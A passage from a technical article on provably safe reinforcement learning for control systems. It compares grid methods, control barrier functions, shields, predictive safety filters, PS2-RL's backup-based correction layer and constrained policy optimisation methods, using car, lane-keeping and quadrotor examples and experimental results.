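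The grid makes the method slow. With 100 points per axis, three state variables give $10^6$ cells, six give $10^{12}$ and ten give $10^{20}$. At eight bytes per cell, storing $V$ takes 8 terabytes in six dimensions and 800 million terabytes in ten. The values are also approximate, so a proof must allow for the error between grid points.

Symbolic control builds this margin into the model. Reissig and Rungger (2017), in *Symbolic Optimal Control*, replace the continuous system with a finite one whose states are cells. For each cell and action, the finite model includes a transition to every cell the real system might enter from any point in the first cell under any permitted disturbance. A controller that succeeds in the worst case in the finite model therefore succeeds on the real system. The method represents hard constraints as infinite costs.

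Coarse cells make the controller too cautious. With cells one metre by one metre per second, a car 3.9 metres from the wall at 3.1 metres per second shares a cell with a car 3 metres away at 4 metres per second. The second car cannot stop in time, so the controller has to treat the whole cell as unsafe, although the first car needs only 2.4 metres to stop. With cells half as wide in each dimension, the worst car in the first car's cell is 3.5 metres away and needs 3.1 metres to stop, so it can stop in time.

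Reissig and Rungger prove that if a task has a solution on a closed and bounded set of starting states, a sufficiently fine grid yields a controller that solves it there. The result covers tasks that must end at some point, such as steering a robot to a target without hitting obstacles. The method is sound and applies to very general dynamics. But a failed search on one grid does not show that the task is impossible, and the number of cells still grows with the dimension as fast as before.

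### Correcting one action at a time

If an engineer already has a formula for an invariant set, keeping the system inside takes little computation. Suppose the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, which is linear in the action $u$ but may be nonlinear in $x$. Engineers call such systems control-affine. A control barrier function $b$ is nonnegative exactly on the invariant set, and in every state of the set some permitted action satisfies

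$$\nabla b(x)^\top \left(f(x) + g(x)u\right) + \alpha\, b(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes. The condition lets $b$ fall, but at a rate of at most $\alpha b$, so it cannot drop below zero.

A safety filter replaces a learned policy's action with the closest action that satisfies the condition and the action limits. Because the condition is linear in the action $u$ for a given state, the correction is a convex quadratic program with one unknown per action component.

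For the car, $b = d - v^2/4$ is a barrier function, and the condition limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a \le -2 + \frac{2\alpha b}{v}.$$

Let $\alpha = 1$ and the speed be 2 m/s. At 5 metres from the wall, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 3 metres it may hold its speed, at 1.5 metres it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 1 metre it must brake fully.

The distance $d$ would not work as a barrier function. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition would be the same for every action. High-order barrier functions take further derivatives until the action appears, but the resulting condition may require more braking than the car can produce. The engineer therefore has to know both the dynamics and a barrier function that respects the action limits. Such a function can be computed on a grid in low dimensions, or with sum-of-squares programming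 for polynomial systems, although Yun and colleagues note that sum-of-squares programming often gives sets much smaller than necessary.

Shields do the same job for finite models. The deletion algorithm determines in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks the others while the system runs. The engineer must know every possible transition, or build a finite model that includes them all, as in symbolic control. Other shields use a model to look ahead while the system runs. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object in *SB-TRPO* that shielding typically needs an accurate model of the dynamics and can require a lot of computation.

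A predictive safety filter uses a plan in place of a barrier function. At each step it searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the system within the constraints and brings it into a small invariant set, with the first action as close as possible to the proposed one. It applies the first action and keeps the rest as an emergency plan. The engineer needs a model and the small invariant set, but doesn't need a formula for a large one. With nonlinear dynamics, the search belongs to a class of constrained control problems that includes QCQP, so the solver may fail on some instances. The controller can then follow the previous plan, which is still safe if the model is right.

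Such a filter can intervene later than a barrier function does. Suppose the car is 1.5 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. If it holds its speed for one step, it will be 1.1 metres from the wall and need 1 metre to stop, so the predictive filter allows it to hold its speed. One step later, the filter requires braking at about 1.5 metres per second squared. The barrier function with $\alpha = 1$ already required that braking at the first step.

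### A safe set that comes from simulation

PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, also starts from a small invariant set, but obtains a larger one without a grid, a formula or a search over plans. The small set, which they call the base set, surrounds an equilibrium $x^*$ at which a constant action keeps the system at rest. Near $x^*$ the dynamics are almost linear, so classical control theory provides a stabilising rule $u = u^* - K(x - x^*)$ and a matrix $P$ with positive eigenvalues such that $(x-x^*)^\top P(x-x^*)$ decreases. The base set is the ellipsoid

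$$\mathcal B = \{x : (x-x^*)^\top P (x-x^*) \le c\}.$$

A theorem guarantees that, for a small enough $c$, the ellipsoid is invariant and lies within the constraints, and the actions stay within their limits. The theorem requires that the equilibrium satisfy the constraints and the action limits with some margin, and that linear feedback can stabilise the system near it.

Outside the base set $\mathcal B$, a neural network serves as a backup policy meant to steer the system into $\mathcal B$. The larger set $\mathcal C_T$ contains every state from which the backup policy reaches $\mathcal B$ within $T$ seconds without violating a constraint. $\mathcal C_T$ is invariant because a system following the backup policy stays on a safe path into $\mathcal B$, and the base controller keeps it there afterwards.

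The controller simulates the backup from the current state and checks whether it arrives safely, so nobody has to verify the neural network for all states at once, which is a coNP-complete problem. A badly trained backup makes $\mathcal C_T$ smaller but does not put unsafe states into it. Unlike the fallback in CALF, this backup need not work from every state, and it might never take control.

### Why the correction is easy and always possible

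Model predictive shielding, an earlier method, roughly lets the learned policy act freely until the system reaches the edge of $\mathcal C_T$, then switches to the backup. PS2-RL instead corrects actions gradually, using conditions like those of a barrier function.

Let $\varphi_s$ be the state that the backup would reach after $s$ seconds from the current state $x$, and let $\Psi_s$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\varphi_s$ with respect to $x$. The simulation provides both. If the controller now takes action $u$, the predicted state for a fixed future moment changes at the rate $\Psi_s(f(x) + g(x)u) - f_b(\varphi_s)$, where $f_b$ is the rate of change of the state under the backup. The subtraction is necessary because the backup has less time left before that moment as real time passes. The safety condition is

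$$\nabla h(\varphi_s)^\top\left[\Psi_s\left(f(x) + g(x)u\right) - f_b(\varphi_s)\right] + \alpha\, h(\varphi_s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } 0 \le s \le T.$$

A similar condition keeps the end of the predicted path in the base set. The simulation gives the values of $\varphi_s$ and $\Psi_s$, so $u$ is the only unknown. Each condition is then affine in $u$ (linear plus a constant), however nonlinear the dynamics are. The closest permitted action can again be found by solving a small convex quadratic program.

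The program has a solution at every state in $\mathcal C_T$, because the backup's own action satisfies every condition. If the controller takes that action, the system follows the predicted path, so the prediction for any fixed moment stays the same and the bracket is zero. The remaining term $\alpha h(\varphi_s)$ is nonnegative because the path is safe. The condition at the end of the path also holds, since the base controller moves states in $\mathcal B$ inwards.

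For the car, let the backup be full braking and let standing still in front of the wall play the part of the base set. The predicted distance after $s$ seconds is $d - vs + s^2$, and the condition becomes

$$-s(a + 2) + \alpha\left(d - vs + s^2\right) \ge 0$$

until the predicted stop. At 1.5 metres and 2 metres per second the car would stop after one second, half a metre from the wall. With $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 1$ the condition is $a \le -1.5$, the same limit as before. The simulation has replaced the formula for the barrier function, and the constraint needed only the distance $d$, because the action affects future distances even though it does not appear in the current rate of change.

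### Training the backup and the policy

Yun and colleagues train the backup first. It receives a reward of $\beta^N$ if it enters the base set safely after $N$ steps, and nothing if it violates a constraint or never arrives. In the lane-keeping task $\beta$ is 0.92, so the reward is 0.43 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.19 after 20. A perfectly trained backup takes the fastest safe route from every state, so $\mathcal C_T$ is as large as possible for a given $T$.

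They then fix the backup and train a second network for the actual task. The last layer of this policy is the quadratic program, and the system executes its solution. Learning algorithms adjust a network by following gradients, so the program's solver also calculates how the corrected action changes with the proposed one. This lets the network take the correction into account as it learns. In principle, a network that can approximate every continuous policy can, with this layer, still approximate every continuous policy that satisfies the conditions.

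The gradients can still lose information. If the car must brake at 1.5 or more, proposals to hold its speed and to accelerate both become braking at 1.5, and a small change to either proposal leaves the corrected action the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare training through the correction with treating it as part of the environment, where the learner only experiences its effects. Aliasing does more harm when training through the correction, but with suitable remedies, such as penalties for proposals that need large corrections, training this way can match or outperform treating the correction as part of the environment. Their analysis assumes a convex set of safe actions for each state, which PS2-RL obtains from its simulation.

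In an ablation on the quadrotor task described below, Yun and colleagues used the layer only as a filter after training. All episodes were still safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when they trained through the layer. When they trained with the layer and then removed it, no episode was safe.

### A lane and a ceiling

Yun and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks whose target paths are designed to leave the safe set. In the first, a vehicle tracks a sine curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of the lane and within 60 degrees of straight ahead. Its three state variables are lateral position, speed and heading. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables tracks a vertical loop of radius 1.5 metres in about 2.1 seconds, flipping over at the top. The loop rises to 3.5 metres, but the ceiling is at 3 metres.

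The comparison includes three kinds of learning without a safety proof. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, used either a low or a high penalty for violations. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty automatically, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected cost. CBF-RL filters actions with a barrier function. One version of PS2-RL used a hand-designed backup instead of the learned one. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The errors below are root mean square distances from the target path, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

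| Method | Lane: error (m) | Lane: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error (m) | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
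| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |

Even a perfect safe driver would have a lateral error of about 0.35 metres, because part of the curve lies outside the lane. PS2-RL's 0.53 is therefore fairly close to the best possible value. Its speed error was 0.80 metres per second, compared with 0.43 with the hand-designed backup, but the reward gives lateral errors about 19 times as much weight as speed errors.

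The learned backup explains much of the improvement. It raised the share of vehicle states with a safe way into the base set from 23 to 33 per cent. For quadrotor states relevant to the loop, the share rose from 60 to 84 per cent, and for those just below the ceiling it rose from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent. In a separate test with a longer horizon, $\mathcal C_T$ covered 98 per cent of the largest invariant set at a speed of 5 metres per second, according to a Hamilton-Jacobi computation. This comparison is possible with three state variables but not with ten.

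The CBF-RL results are weak evidence about barrier functions in general. No practical method could compute a suitable one for the quadrotor, so Yun and colleagues used a high-order barrier function that can correct only the thrust and ignores the ability to turn. They also had to clip its corrections to the action limits, which removes the guarantee. Model predictive shielding should in theory have kept the vehicle safe, but violations occurred, which they attribute to rapid switching between controllers near the edge of the lane.

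SAC with a high penalty had no safety proof, but it was safe in all 10,000 lane-keeping episodes. On the quadrotor task, it exceeded the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres. Its safety in the first task therefore did not ensure safety in the second, whereas the same safety argument for PS2-RL applies to both.

### The title and the theorems

The "provably safe" in the paper's title depends on several conditions. The dynamics must be known and deterministic, because the safety of every action depends on a simulation, and a disturbance that the model omits can push the system out of $\mathcal C_T$. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints that depend on perception, and hardware tests to future work. They also describe a version that replaces the equations with a differentiable simulator, but its constraints are only local approximations, so it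 would need extra margins.

There must also be an equilibrium that satisfies the constraints. A moving system can have one, depending on which variables belong to the state. The vehicle's state excludes its forward position, so driving straight ahead at 5 metres per second counts as an equilibrium. The paper confirms that the ellipsoid respects the constraints and the action limits for both tasks. Invariance also requires the nonlinear part of the dynamics to be small enough throughout the ellipsoid. This is plausible for the vehicle, because inside the ellipsoid its speed stays within 0.35 metres per second of 5 and its heading within 0.11 radians of straight ahead.

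The guarantee covers only starting states in $\mathcal C_T$. In both experiments, Yun and colleagues accepted a starting state only if the simulated backup reached the base set safely from it, so the 100 per cent safety rate applies only to accepted states. A better backup or a longer horizon might also keep the system safe when it starts from a rejected state.

The software differs from the theorem in some smaller ways. The theorem imposes the conditions at every moment of the predicted path, but the program checks them at 21 predicted states for the vehicle and 101 for the quadrotor. Safety between two decisions requires a sufficiently fast control rate. The derivatives $\Psi_s$ also assume a smooth backup, although control can change abruptly where the backup switches from the neural network to the base controller. None of this led to a violation in the tests, but a complete proof for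 the software would have to bound these errors.

The theorem about performance is weaker than the one about safety. The best policy that satisfies the conditions is optimal only among the policies that this backup certifies. If those include the best safe policy overall, the two are the same. The learning algorithm may not find even the best certified policy, but this affects only the reward and not safety, because the layer corrects whatever action the network outputs.

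The work per decision is small enough to justify the word "scalable". Computing the derivatives takes a number of operations proportional to $Tn^3$ for $n$ state variables at a fixed time step. For the quadrotor, this is on the order of 100,000 operations, compared with $10^{20}$ cells for a grid. A decision took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle and 0.62 for the quadrotor on a graphics processor. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time to 0.82 milliseconds, and all episodes remained safe. The backup trained in 14 and 40 minutes, and the task policies in 4.35 and 12.75 hours. Ten state variables are far too many for a grid of this kind, but far fewer than the pixels in a camera image.

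Of the four properties in the trade-off, PS2-RL keeps speed and, under its assumptions, soundness. It gives up completeness, because no theorem guarantees that training will find a backup for every state that has one. It keeps some generality, since it applies to many control-affine systems with a known model and a suitable equilibrium. The NP-hardness theorem does not rule out this combination, because linear control theory provides a safe policy near the equilibrium, and elsewhere the method may fail to certify a state.

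In the paper, "end-to-end" means training through the correction layer. The engineer still supplies a model, a safe set and a base set for each machine, so PS2-RL, like the monitored system of Hunt and colleagues, is not end-to-end in the sense of the 2024 claim. Yun and colleagues themselves write that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

### Hard constraints without a proof

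Other recent methods aim at hard constraints without requiring a model. SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues presented in December 2025, aims to reduce the expected cost of violations to zero, which is equivalent to satisfying the hard constraint.

SB-TRPO modifies CPO, which changes the policy in small steps. If the cost limit is zero and no policy reachable in one step satisfies it, CPO uses the whole step to reduce cost and ignores the reward. This can produce a robot that is fairly safe because it does little. SB-TRPO requires each step to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction (75 per cent in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward.

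Wagner and colleagues prove that, if a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version of the algorithm in finite decision processes converges to zero cost and to the highest reward that any zero-cost policy achieves. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many exact updates, so the policy may still be unsafe after any finite number of them. The theorem also does not cover the practical algorithm, which estimates gradients from sampled runs. The difficulty here comes from missing information and enormous state spaces, not from NP-hardness.

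In seven simulated tasks, the share of episodes without any violation was as follows.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows a circle | 99% | 99% |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 100% | 100% |
| Swimming robot with a speed limit | 98% | 99% |
| Point robot pushes a box | 79% | 77% |
| Car pushes a box | 71% | 93% |
| Point robot reaches goals | 68% | 86% |
| Car reaches goals | 66% | 82% |

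CPO looks safer than SB-TRPO in several rows, but in the last four tasks its average reward was negative, while SB-TRPO's was positive. SB-TRPO still committed a violation in about one episode in three when driving the car to its goals. None of the eleven methods compared came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates are partly responsible, and recommend adding safeguards when deploying such a policy.

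The method of Hao and colleagues, from November 2026, learns to estimate future risk and chooses updates that both improve the reward and reduce this risk. They prove that the updates do both when the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. Near the end of training, the method's violation rates on four navigation tasks were 4.91, 0.48, 0.30 and 4.49 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable with those for SB-TRPO, because the two papers' test conditions must differ. Both papers test CPO on a car that must reach goals, but CPO's violation rate was 18 per cent in one and 47 per cent in the other.

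A failure rate of 0.3 per cent is still about three failures in a thousand runs. A correction layer could remove them, because PS2-RL's safety theorem holds for any policy that proposes the actions, including one trained with SB-TRPO. But the layer needs a model of the dynamics, which methods like SB-TRPO were designed to do without.
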